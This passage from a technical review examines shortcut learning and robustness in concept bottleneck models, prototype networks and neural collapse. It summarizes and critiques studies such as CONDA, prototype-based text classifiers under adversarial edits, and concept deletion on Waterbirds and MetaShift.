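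### Adapting a concept bottleneck to new data

A CBM can also change after deployment. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three ways in which a concept bottleneck on a frozen encoder can fail:

- **The concept scores are unstable.** Noise changes the score for "black wings" although the wings are the same.
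- **The label layer relies on the wrong concepts.** The score for "grass" is correctly high for a waterbird on land, but the label layer has learned that grass means landbird.
- **The concept set is incomplete.** If no concept describes the bird itself, no label layer can work on both the old and the new backgrounds.

Their method, CONDA, has one step for each failure. It first adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores for each class resemble those seen in training, then adjusts the label layer, and finally adds a few new concepts. It needs no labels for the new data because it uses the more confident of two predictions, one from zero-shot CLIP and one from a linear probe, as a provisional label.

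Choi and colleagues applied CONDA to a post-hoc CBM, a label-free CBM and a CBM whose concepts were learned without names. They used five shifted datasets. Two were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs. In Waterbirds, the training birds all had their usual background and the test birds all had the opposite one. In MetaShift, the training photographs showed cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test photographs showed both animals with shelves. In Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides, the test slides came from a new hospital.

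In the table, the CBM columns give accuracy on shifted data before and after adaptation.

| Shifted data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | CBM with unnamed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 81.2% → 84.6% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 52.2% → 54.8% | 72.3% → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 46.2% → 62.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
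| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 83.7% → 93.9% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 91.8% → 93.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

Adaptation moved most of the models towards the accuracy of the better source of provisional labels. Models that started below that level improved, and the CBM with unnamed concepts got worse on the three datasets where it had started higher. The adapted models seem to have copied the predictions of classifiers without a bottleneck.

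The corruption tests used only the second of five strengths. At the highest strength, the encoder's own predictions were too poor to serve as provisional labels, so CONDA helps a CBM least at that strength.

Before adaptation, the named-concept CBMs were slightly less accurate than the probe on corrupted images. The unnamed-concept CBM was more accurate than the probe, but its 17-point lead on clean CIFAR-100 is suspicious. Choi and colleagues define all their CBMs as linear classifiers of the embedding, so a well-trained probe should come closer to that CBM's accuracy. Either the probe was poorly tuned or the unnamed-concept CBM had additional trained parts.

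The Waterbirds result is more relevant to shortcuts. All three CBMs reached at least 97.8% accuracy on the training backgrounds but only 32 to 46% on the reversed ones, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the linear probe's 54.1%. The post-hoc CBM did worst, and its concepts described nature, colours and textures but never a bird. The 112 concepts in TravelingBirds were all bird attributes, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

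CONDA raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy by almost 29 points, partly because the model learned the reversed shortcut. After adaptation, it treated land-related concepts as evidence for a waterbird, so it could fail again if waterbirds appeared against water backgrounds. Three of the five added concepts matched "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which describe the bird rather than the background, but waterbirds and landbirds have all three.

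On MetaShift, in contrast, every CBM beat the linear probe by 3 to 10 points before adaptation. The shelves in the test photographs were new, and the models had not learned to associate them with either animal. A bottleneck may help a model ignore unfamiliar backgrounds even if the model still depends on familiar ones.

### Prototypes in text classifiers

Prototype networks compare each input with learned reference points, called prototypes, and it seems plausible that a small change to the input would rarely change which prototype is closest. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested this on language models in *Robust Text Classification*. They replaced the usual classification layer with one that predicts the class from the distances between a text's representation and each prototype. They used BERT, BART and Electra as encoders and froze all but the last layer in both the prototype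 and standard models.

Like ProtoPNet, these models add a clustering loss to the classification loss. The clustering loss pulls each text towards its nearest prototype, and its weight $\lambda_c$ controls how tightly the texts cluster. Two more terms, each with its own weight, keep every prototype close to a real training text and push the prototypes apart.

Five automatic attacks made edits meant to preserve the meaning of the texts. One edit changed "breeze" to "wind", and another inserted spaces and digits into "embarrassingly foolish". In the first setting, each attack searched for edits that fooled the specific model being tested. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, first without prototypes and then with them.

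| Attack | What it changes | News articles | Wikipedia articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words, using the context | 17.0% → 7.7% | 13.9% → 9.8% | 82.5% → 42.8% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 78.0% → 42.6% | 24.8% → 17.3% | 79.7% → 41.0% |
| PWWS | Words | 69.8% → 47.0% | 31.6% → 21.6% | 99.9% → 79.7% |
| TextBugger | Words and characters | 45.7% → 30.4% | 22.0% → 13.0% | 83.9% → 57.7% |
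| TextFooler | Words, using synonyms | 88.8% → 70.5% | 61.3% → 41.0% | 99.9% → 79.8% |

The prototypes also lowered the success rate of every attack on BART and Electra. In the second setting, Sourati and colleagues collected edits that had fooled three other language models and gave every model the same edited texts. On film reviews, the gains in accuracy were then much smaller, at most 6.3 points. Prototypes may therefore have helped in the first setting partly by making harmful edits harder for the attack to find. On a separate set of edited film-review sentences, filtered partly by people, prototypes raised accuracy by 9 to 21 points.

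For these comparisons, Sourati and colleagues chose the most robust of up to 270 combinations of prototype count, distance measure and three loss weights. With those settings, prototypes improved accuracy in 93.7% of the conditions where all models received the same edits, compared with an average of 31.2% across all settings. Someone who can't tune prototypes on similar edits shouldn't expect the larger figure. Training a standard model on edited texts gave better results than prototypes in 71.2% of the conditions, although it requires extra data.

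Attacks on the prototype models succeeded more often as $\lambda_c$ rose and clustering tightened, which Sourati and colleagues attribute to less varied representations. The harm comes from a penalty that pulls texts towards explicit prototypes, but classes can also cluster tightly without prototypes.

Models with only two prototypes were also less robust, while those with four or more did about equally well. The news dataset has four classes and the Wikipedia dataset has nine, so two prototypes is fewer than one per class. The result is therefore better evidence that two prototypes are too few for these datasets than that a small number is generally harmful.

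Prototypes can help people see where a model went wrong, even when they don't prevent the error. In one example, an edit changed "saint" to "street" in a Wikipedia article about a person, and the model classified the article as one about a place. The edit also changed which two prototypes contributed most to the classification, from two near articles about people to two near articles about places.

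### Stable prototypes in images

Schlinge and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison on images. They tested ProtoPNet, whose prototypes each belong to one class, and two networks that share prototypes between classes, ProtoPool and PIPNet. ProtoPool uses a common pool of 205 prototypes for 200 bird species, where ProtoPNet had 2,000. PIPNet uses each channel of its last feature map as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors, and a training loss makes two altered copies of the same image patch activate the same channel.

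For the stability test, Schlinge and colleagues slightly altered each image by raising the brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifting the hue, adding noise and blur, and applying light JPEG compression. They then measured how much the prototypes' scores, their locations in the image and the final prediction changed. They used photographs of birds and cars, the AWA2 dataset of animals with labelled attributes, and NICO, a set of animals in varied surroundings.

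ProtoPNet was more sensitive to these changes on NICO than on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that it relies on simple, low-level features when the classes are easy to tell apart, which would fit the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found. But the datasets also differ in other ways. The bird and car photographs were cropped to the object, while the description of NICO mentions no cropping, and ProtoPNet had only 50 prototypes on NICO. The test also didn't remove or reverse a particular feature, so it shows that ProtoPNet is sensitive to image quality but not which feature is responsible.

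ProtoPool was more stable than ProtoPNet on NICO and AWA2. Sharing prototypes across classes may encourage ones that work for several animals, much as sharing a concept across species can make it less likely to depend on a shortcut. ProtoPool didn't have this advantage on the bird images, where useful shared prototypes were hard to find and it reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet.

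PIPNet had the most stable prototypes and the highest accuracy on all four datasets, including 74.0% on the bird dataset. Its stability comes partly from its training loss, which rewards giving the same response to altered copies of a patch. All the networks trained on images with altered colours and brightness, but only PIPNet's loss compared the copies.

A stable prototype can still represent the background. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most on the bird photographs, perhaps because many species share the same surroundings. In the example images from NICO and AWA2, PIPNet focused more on the background than it did on the other datasets, although it remained the most stable network. ProtoPNet's pruning step is meant to remove background prototypes. On the bird photographs, it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point, but didn't noticeably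 reduce the overlap with the background.

Schlinge and colleagues also split NICO by background colour, so the training and test photographs had different surroundings. All the networks reached about 90% accuracy, which is hard to interpret without the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same split, or of the same prototype networks on familiar backgrounds. All of them started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of animals. The split changes background colours but doesn't pair each animal with one background in training and another at test.

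### Similar to the network, different to a person

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the assumption that patches with similar representations also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in both directions on bird photographs, using ProtoPNets with three encoders.

The first experiment added noise designed to move a prototype's best match to another part of the bird. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which people can hardly see. Before the change, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the test photograph. Afterward, it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy wouldn't have revealed the false explanation.

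The second experiment used ordinary compression. Hoffmann and colleagues selected 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training images as low-quality JPEG files. They then gave the trained networks two versions of each test photograph from those species, one compressed and one not. The two versions look much alike to a person, but without the compression marks, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. Some scores dropped more than others, so which prototypes mattered also changed.

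Compression acts as a shortcut in this experiment, although it usually counts as a corruption. The training images of half the species are compressed, so the network can use compression marks to identify which half an image belongs to. Without the marks, an image from a compressed species looks like one from the other half. This is a correlation shift because the relation between the marks and the label has changed.

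Inspecting the prototypes can expose a background shortcut, but it is much less useful for finding a shortcut that people can barely see. Here, the prototype showed part of a bird, with no sign that the network was also using the compression marks. A similar problem could arise in medical data if one hospital supplies most of the images of a disease and its scanner leaves a faint pattern. Adversarial training and data augmentation made the ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate.

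The compression experiment shows that a prototype network can learn a shortcut, but not whether it relies on the shortcut more than an ordinary network would. Testing this would require training the same encoder with and without prototypes and comparing the two when the shortcut reverses. Sourati and colleagues compared prototype networks with ordinary ones, but only on edits meant to preserve the text's meaning. Schlinge and colleagues changed the backgrounds but compared prototype networks only with one another. Neither study therefore shows whether prototypes increase or reduce reliance on a shortcut. TravelingBirds would be a suitable test because it switches the background, a known feature, and leaves the bird the same.

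## Tightly clustered classes in trained networks

An ordinary classifier that trains for long enough pulls its representations into tight clusters, without the extra loss that a prototype network needs. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. A collapsed network discards the differences between inputs of the same class, much as a designed bottleneck might, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or hurts performance on unfamiliar data.

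### The four properties

Neural collapse appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, lists four properties of the last representation before the classification layer:

1. The representations of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
2. The class means lie equally far from their common centre and point as far away from one another as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of these directions is $-1/(K-1)$, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. The general shape is a simplex.
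3. The classification layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest.

The first property matters most here. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it for two classes by dividing the spread within the classes by the squared distance between their means:

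$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2} .$$

Suppose two photographs of cats have the representations (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and two photographs of dogs have (9, 3) and (11, −3). The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). Each representation's squared distance from its class mean is 1 + 9 = 10, so $V = 20/200 = 0.1$. If further training brings every representation ten times closer to its class mean, $V$ falls to 0.001.

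Another common measure, NC1, covers all the classes at once:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. NC1 counts spread only along directions in which the class means differ. In the example, it ignores the vertical spread and equals 0.02.

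### What a classifier gains and loses

Kothapalli reviews a proof that merging the inputs of a class, by giving each one the class's average output, never raises the expected cross-entropy loss, which is the usual training loss. For example, if the correct class leads by a score of 1 on one cat photograph and by 3 on another, the losses are 0.31 and 0.05, which average 0.18. If both photographs had a lead of 2, the loss would be 0.13. The average falls because raising the lead from 1 to 2 reduces the loss by more than lowering it from 3 to 2 increases it.

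Many theories of collapse extend this argument to the last representation by letting it take any value, ignoring that earlier layers must compute it from an image. These theories explain why clusters form, but not whether a network uses the bird or the background to assign a photograph to a cluster.

Tight clustering hurts performance when a later task needs the differences that the network discarded. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes a network that learns to sort ten types of image into two groups of five. If every image in a group has the same representation, a later classifier for all ten types can name only one type per group, so it gets at most 20% of the images right.

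Hui and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eight of the classes in CIFAR-10. They first trained a ResNet18, a small CNN, to separate animals from objects. They saved it at several stages of training and fine-tuned each saved version to recognize all eight classes. Versions with stronger collapse ended with lower accuracy, and the same happened when a network learned to separate odd from even digits before learning all ten. These are correlations across stages of training, and the more collapsed versions had also trained for longer, which may have changed them in other ways.

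### Detecting unfamiliar inputs or learning new classes

A collapsed layer may still help detect inputs that belong to none of the training classes. If the training classes occupy small, separate regions, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) studied this kind of detection together with transfer to new classes in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*.

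They trained networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and tested them on eight other datasets, including flowers, aircraft and birds. For transfer, they measured a linear probe's error on the new dataset's classes. For detection, they computed a score from the network's class scores $f_k(x)$,

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

and treated images with a low score as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, so random scores would have an error of 95%.

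Across the layers of a trained VGG17, an older type of CNN, stronger collapse correlated with better detection of unfamiliar images (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60). Later layers tend to have stronger collapse and are also more specialized for the training classes, so these correlations can't separate the effect of collapse from that of depth.

Harun and colleagues concluded that one representation can't work well for both transfer and detection, so they split the network into an encoder and a projector. The encoder produces the representation used for transfer. The projector maps it to a more collapsed representation used for classification and detection.

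To spread out the encoder's representations, they added a loss based on the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the representation scaled to length 1. Halving every nearest-neighbour distance adds 0.69 to this loss, and the loss grows without limit as the distances approach zero. The formula comes from a standard estimate of entropy. Harun and colleagues show that the entropy of a continuous representation falls towards minus infinity as its classes shrink to points, so rewarding high entropy prevents full collapse. An information bottleneck does the opposite, since it penalizes entropy.

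The projector has two layers whose weights form a simplex and stay fixed during training, and its output is scaled to length 1. Both choices push the output towards the collapsed arrangement.

| Network | Stage | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
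| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In every network, the encoder transferred better than the projector, which was better at detecting unfamiliar images. Even so, the projector of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, failed to flag 83.2% of them.

The method also helped ViT-Tiny less than this comparison suggests. An ordinary ViT-Tiny, trained without the regularizer or the projector, had a transfer error of 52.7% and an NC1 of 2.47. The method's encoder was much less collapsed but transferred no better. VGG17's transfer error, however, fell from 49.5% to 41.9%.

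### Changing the collapse during training

Harun and colleagues also retrained VGG17 with one part of the method changed at a time. This gives better evidence about causes than comparing layers, but only the two rows marked "loss" change the training loss, while the others change the architecture.

| Change | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error | Projector NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 2.18 | 41.9% | 0.39 | 65.1% |
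| Loss: no entropy regularizer | 1.31 | 44.6% | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| Loss: squared error, not cross-entropy | 2.27 | 59.6% | 0.47 | 71.8% |
| Batch normalization, not group normalization | 1.40 | 52.0% | 0.37 | 69.5% |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.4% | 0.50 | 74.0% |
| Fixed classification layer | 3.79 | 57.4% | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| Projector with one layer | 1.67 | 45.4% | 0.38 | 87.4% |

Removing the entropy regularizer made the encoder more collapsed and raised its transfer error by 2.7 percentage points, as expected. But it also made the projector more collapsed, and detection got slightly worse.

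Other changes had large effects that differences in collapse can't explain. With squared error, the encoder was about as collapsed as in the full method, but its transfer error was almost 18 points higher. The one-layer projector was also about as collapsed as the full one, but its detection error was 22 points higher.

The type of normalization affected transfer error more than the regularizer did. Batch normalization rescales activations using the other images in the batch, while group normalization uses only the image itself. The network with batch normalization had a transfer error of 52.0%, compared with 44.6% for the one without the regularizer, although their encoder NC1 values were similar (1.40 and 1.31).

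A smaller experiment by Harun and colleagues better isolates the regularizer's effect. They trained an ordinary VGG17, without a projector, on only ten ImageNet classes and varied the regularizer's weight from 0 to 1. Transfer error fell from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on the ten training classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. Spreading the representations can therefore improve transfer while making the network somewhat less accurate on the original task.

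In all these experiments, "generalization" means transfer to new classes, though the pets dataset includes boxers and Chihuahuas, which are also ImageNet-100 classes. The probe is trained on the new labels, so it can use whichever retained differences help predict them. Under a correlation shift, the labels stay the same and nothing is retrained.

An encoder trained to recognize waterbirds, for example, could reduce collapse by spreading out its representations according to species or background. Either could help a later probe, but spreading by background could also preserve a shortcut. The results of Harun and colleagues don't show which kind of spread occurs.

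### When collapse carries over to new classes

Galanti and colleagues had argued that collapse helps transfer. They considered few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns new classes from a few labelled examples each. If the new classes also form tight clusters, a handful of examples is enough to locate each class mean. They prove that when $k$ classes have the same value of $V$ for every pair and $n$ examples each, assigning inputs to the nearest estimated mean has an expected error of at most

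$$16\,(k-1)\,V\,\Big(1+\frac1n\Big).$$

For two classes with five examples each, the bound is 1.9% at the collapsed value of 0.001 from the example above. At the earlier value of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Galanti and colleagues argue that classes the network has never seen should also cluster if it was trained on enough classes. They treat each class as a single training example drawn from a distribution of classes. As with ordinary examples, what holds on average for enough training classes should also hold for new ones from the same distribution. In their bound, the gap between training and new classes shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training classes, provided that the class means stay apart.

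In one experiment, networks were trained on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes from four image datasets. With more training classes, the training classes became less tightly clustered, classes not seen in training became more tightly clustered, and few-shot accuracy rose. The unseen classes were still much less tightly clustered than the training classes on every dataset except one of handwritten characters.

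Hui and colleagues replied that this isn't collapse. By their definition, a network collapses on test data only if the spread goes to zero as training continues on a fixed, finite dataset. They also argued that the strong form of test collapse, in which every test image lands on the mean of its correct class, is unrealistic, because it would require a network trained on ten photographs to classify almost every new photograph as well as any classifier could.

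In experiments on five image datasets, the spread within classes became very small on training images in many cases but levelled off well above zero on test images. Increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images reduced the spread on test images but increased it on training images. A claim about collapse therefore needs to specify whether it describes training or test data.

Hui and colleagues add that a classifier with better test accuracy will almost inevitably have less spread on test images, so the spread may not explain the accuracy. The same objection applies to the few-shot results. New classes that form tight clusters far apart are, almost by definition, easy to learn from a few examples.

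### The number and variety of training classes

Much of the disagreement disappears when the training classes and the new classes are considered separately. The tight clusters that helped few-shot learning were in the new classes. In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, the networks that transferred best had the weakest collapse on their training classes, which agrees with the results of Hui and colleagues and with the general pattern in the results of Harun and colleagues.

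The number of training classes may explain how a network can have one without the other. A network that separates only animals from objects can discard the difference between a cat and a frog. A network with 60 classes has to keep many more distinctions, some of which will also separate new classes. The entropy regularizer also helped more with fewer classes. At a weight of 0.1, it reduced transfer error by 8.9 points with ten training classes and by 1.9 points with 100, although the 100-class network also had a fixed projector.

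This explanation is confounded because adding classes usually adds training images too. Hui and colleagues found that adding images alone reduced the spread on test data.

The evidence on the variety of classes is weaker. Galanti and colleagues assume that new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes. Two of their datasets, both made from CIFAR-100 classes, differ in how closely they meet this assumption. CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes on the same side of the split, so its new classes are less like the training classes. With five examples per class, accuracy was 82.9% on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100. But the new classes in FC-100 also resemble one another more, which makes them harder for any network to tell apart.

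In the VGG17 results of Harun and colleagues, how much collapse raises the error doesn't clearly depend on how unusual the new images are. Using the projector instead of the encoder raised the error by 8 points on STL-10 (common animals and vehicles), 39 points on flowers, and 41 points on NINCO (varied objects chosen to have no overlap with ImageNet's classes). A better test would keep the number of classes and images fixed and change only how varied the classes are.

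### Clusters that are tight in only one direction

A representation can separate classes without discarding all the variation within them. In the example with cats and dogs, only the horizontal position separates the classes, so the vertical position could record the animal's pose without causing any errors.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure only the spread along the line between two class means and divide it by the squared distance between them. In the example this is 1/100 = 0.01 for each class. If the class means are known exactly, the error for a pair of classes is at most four times this value, or 4%. The bound based on total spread would be 160%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%.

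Luthra and colleagues trained four types of network on photographs without their labels, which they used only to measure the result. During training, the spread along the line between class means fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the total spread fell much less. These networks can therefore form classes that are easy to separate and still keep differences that another task might need.

The same work proves that if two independent sets of labels both have a small spread along their separating lines, those lines must be nearly perpendicular. With two classes in each set, equally distant means and a spread of 0.01, the cosine between the lines is at most 0.2. Luthra and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial images in which shape, size, colour and background varied independently. If bird type and background were arranged this way, a classifier could use one and ignore the other.

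But a shortcut isn't independent of the label in the training data, so the proof doesn't cover it. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, the line that separates the bird types may also partly separate the backgrounds.

### Collapse when a shortcut is present

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on shortcuts, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They suspected that collapse makes a classifier more biased. If most waterbirds in the training data are on water, those photographs determine the class mean, and a new photograph of a waterbird on land may fall far from that mean.

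To test this, they measured NC1 during training on four datasets with known shortcuts, two of images (Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces) and two of text. They found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four within the usual training time, and NC1 still hadn't approached zero after more than three times as many steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Standard networks rely on shortcuts in these datasets, so shortcut reliance doesn't seem to require full collapse.

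The way Hill and colleagues computed NC1 for the image networks weakens this conclusion. They used 100,352 numbers per image, which matches the size of a ResNet50's final 7-by-7 grid of features before the network averages it into the 2,048 numbers that the classification layer receives. A bird's position in the photograph affects the grid much more than the average, so the averaged representation may have been more collapsed than these results suggest.

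Hill and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that collapse produces less biased representations of groups such as waterbirds on land, and other work finding that it makes such groups harder to separate. These findings could be compatible, because if waterbirds on land and on water have the same representation, the groups are inseparable and the background can't affect the prediction.

Since Hill and colleagues measured collapse without changing it, their results don't show whether stronger or weaker collapse would reduce reliance on a shortcut. Training a network on Waterbirds with the entropy regularizer of Harun and colleagues would test this more directly.

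Retraining only the last layer, with the rest of the network frozen, improved accuracy on the worst-classified group mainly when the retraining data had a better balance of groups, such as more images of waterbirds on land. This can work only if the frozen representation still contains usable information about the bird.

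## Removing or correcting parts of a bottleneck after training

Retraining the last layer shows whether a frozen representation contains usable information, but not which parts the original classifier relied on. A researcher can find that out by keeping all the weights fixed, deleting or overwriting one part of the bottleneck, and seeing which predictions change. The image and the rest of the bottleneck stay the same, so any change must come from the edit. Accuracy on shifted images is less direct evidence, because it also depends on how the shift affects the encoder and every other part of the bottleneck.

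Edits can still mislead. Suppose a concept bottleneck gives each photograph the score

$$s = 2 \cdot \text{water} + \text{webbed feet} - 1.5,$$

where each concept is 0 or 1, and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. The table shows two ways of deleting the water concept. The average of 0.5 assumes that half the training photographs show water.

| Photograph | Original score | Water set to 0 | Water set to its average, 0.5 |
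|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Landbird on land | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The original model classifies every bird by its background. It predicts "landbird" every time when water is set to 0, but it gets every bird right when water is set to 0.5, so it has learned something about the birds themselves. If nearly all the waterbirds in training were on water, few training examples had webbed feet without water, and training never forced the model to handle that combination correctly. A fall in accuracy after an edit may therefore come from an unfamiliar input to the last layer as well as from the missing information.

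An edit can also leave the model relying on a shortcut. If "lake" and "harbor" both indicate water, deleting one may change very little. And editing the bottleneck doesn't change the encoder, so the score for webbed feet may still depend on the background.

### Masking bits by their entropy

Schoots and Cope (2023) deleted bits from a discrete bottleneck in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their encoder turns an image into a string of 64 to 512 bits. A second network receives the string together with 3 to 20 images and must pick out the one the encoder saw. They trained 54 such pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the 51 that converged. The task needs no labels, so they could test the same networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of plants and microscope images of colorectal tissue.

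If a bit equals 1 for a fraction $p$ of images, its entropy is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A bit that is 1 for half the images has an entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 for only 2% of them has an entropy of 0.14. Schoots and Cope suspected that low-entropy bits would be unreliable on new data. A network trained on one photograph of a rare tree may have memorized the photograph's pixels instead of learning what such trees look like.

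Rare features are also less useful for the task. With three images to choose from and a single bit, the paper's formula gives a 58% chance of picking the right image if half of all images have the feature and 42% if a tenth have it, compared with 33% for guessing.

After training, they replaced 15 to 25% of the bits with 0.5, choosing either the lowest-entropy bits, the highest-entropy bits, or a random selection. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations.

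| Masked bits | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Plants | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 ± 8.0 | +9.4 ± 15.6 | +3.0 ± 23.7 | −2.0 ± 14.3 |
| Random | +2.5 ± 12.3 | +4.2 ± 13.7 | +2.1 ± 19.6 | +3.4 ± 10.9 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 ± 21.4 | −16.6 ± 5.3 | −18.5 ± 21.8 | −7.8 ± 19.0 |

The title's claim is true only if masking low-entropy bits helps more than masking random ones. Masking low-entropy bits did better by 5.2 points on MNIST but by only 0.9 on the plants, and it did 5.4 points worse on the tissue images. The claim therefore holds for at most one of the three datasets.

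On MNIST, the advantage of low-entropy masking came from the easier versions of the task. With a quarter of the bits masked, networks trained to choose among three images gained 16.6 points of accuracy from low-entropy masking and 6.5 from random masking, and those trained with five images gained 22.2 and 9.5. With 10 or 20 images, neither kind of masking changed accuracy by more than about 3 points. On the tissue images, random masking did better at every level of difficulty.

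The standard deviations are larger than nearly all the average changes. With 51 networks, a standard deviation of 23.7 implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the gain of 3.0 on the plants could easily be due to chance. Schoots and Cope report that every change in the table is statistically significant, but they may have counted several tests of the same network as separate observations.

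Random masking also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, which had no distribution shift. Schoots and Cope ruled out overfitting as the cause but have no explanation. Whatever causes that gain may also cause some of the gains on the other datasets. The replacement value, 0.5, could matter too. It is about the average of a high-entropy bit, but for a bit that is nearly always 0, it gives the second network an unusual input.

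None of these datasets has a planted shortcut, and low entropy is a poor way to identify one. If half the training birds are on water, a bit that encodes whether the background is water has the highest possible entropy, so this method would keep it.

### Deleting the cat concept

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) edited models whose training data contained a known shortcut. In their five-class task from MetaShift, most beds in the training photographs had cats on or near them, while the beds in the test photographs appeared with dogs.

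One study compared two concept bottlenecks, both using CLIP's concept scores and about ten concepts per class. The linear model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The Hoeffding model (HCBM) replaces each weight with a curve fitted by decision trees, so a concept's contribution can rise steeply at some threshold and then level off. After training, the cat concept's contribution was set to zero without any retraining.

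| Class | Linear, original | Linear, cat deleted | HCBM, original | HCBM, cat deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| Airplane | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Car | 93% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Cow | 94% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Keyboard | 92% | 98% | 85% | 90% |

Accuracy on the shifted photographs gave little indication of how much the linear model depended on the cat concept. The two models averaged 90.6% and 91.2%, and the linear one recognized most of the beds even though the cats were gone. The extent of its dependence became clear only after the deletion.

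The cat concept must also have contributed to predictions on photographs of dogs. Its score measures how well the whole image matches the word "cat" in CLIP, and a photograph of a dog on a bed probably matches better than one of an airplane. Much of the shortcut therefore seems to have still worked after the shift from cats to dogs. Photographs of beds with no animal on them would have been a harder test.

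The result does not show that the linear model relied fully on the shortcut, although Bénard and colleagues conclude that it did. Deleting a large positive contribution lowers the score for "bed" on every photograph, while the constant term keeps its trained value. As in the waterbird example, the remaining concepts could still distinguish beds from the other classes if the constant were adjusted.

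They ran the same test on five other shifts, involving beds and tables. Across all six, deletion lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% and HCBM's from 84.8% to 83.1%. HCBM didn't always lose less accuracy than the linear model. When the animal by the table changed from a dog to a cat, both lost about 6 points, and when books were the shortcut, deletion didn't affect the linear model at all. Deletion was useful for diagnosis but did not repair the models, since it never raised the linear model's average accuracy and raised HCBM's only once, by 0.4 points.

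### Deleting concepts or retraining without them

Repair usually requires retraining after the concepts are removed. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) proposes that an expert remove the undesired concepts and that the model then be retrained to work without them. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the last layer after dropping the concepts most affected by corruption. On Waterbirds, Bénard and colleagues compared deletion alone with deletion followed by retraining. They sorted HCBM's concepts by hand into bird concepts, such as "duck-like body", and background concepts, such as "harbor" and "lake".

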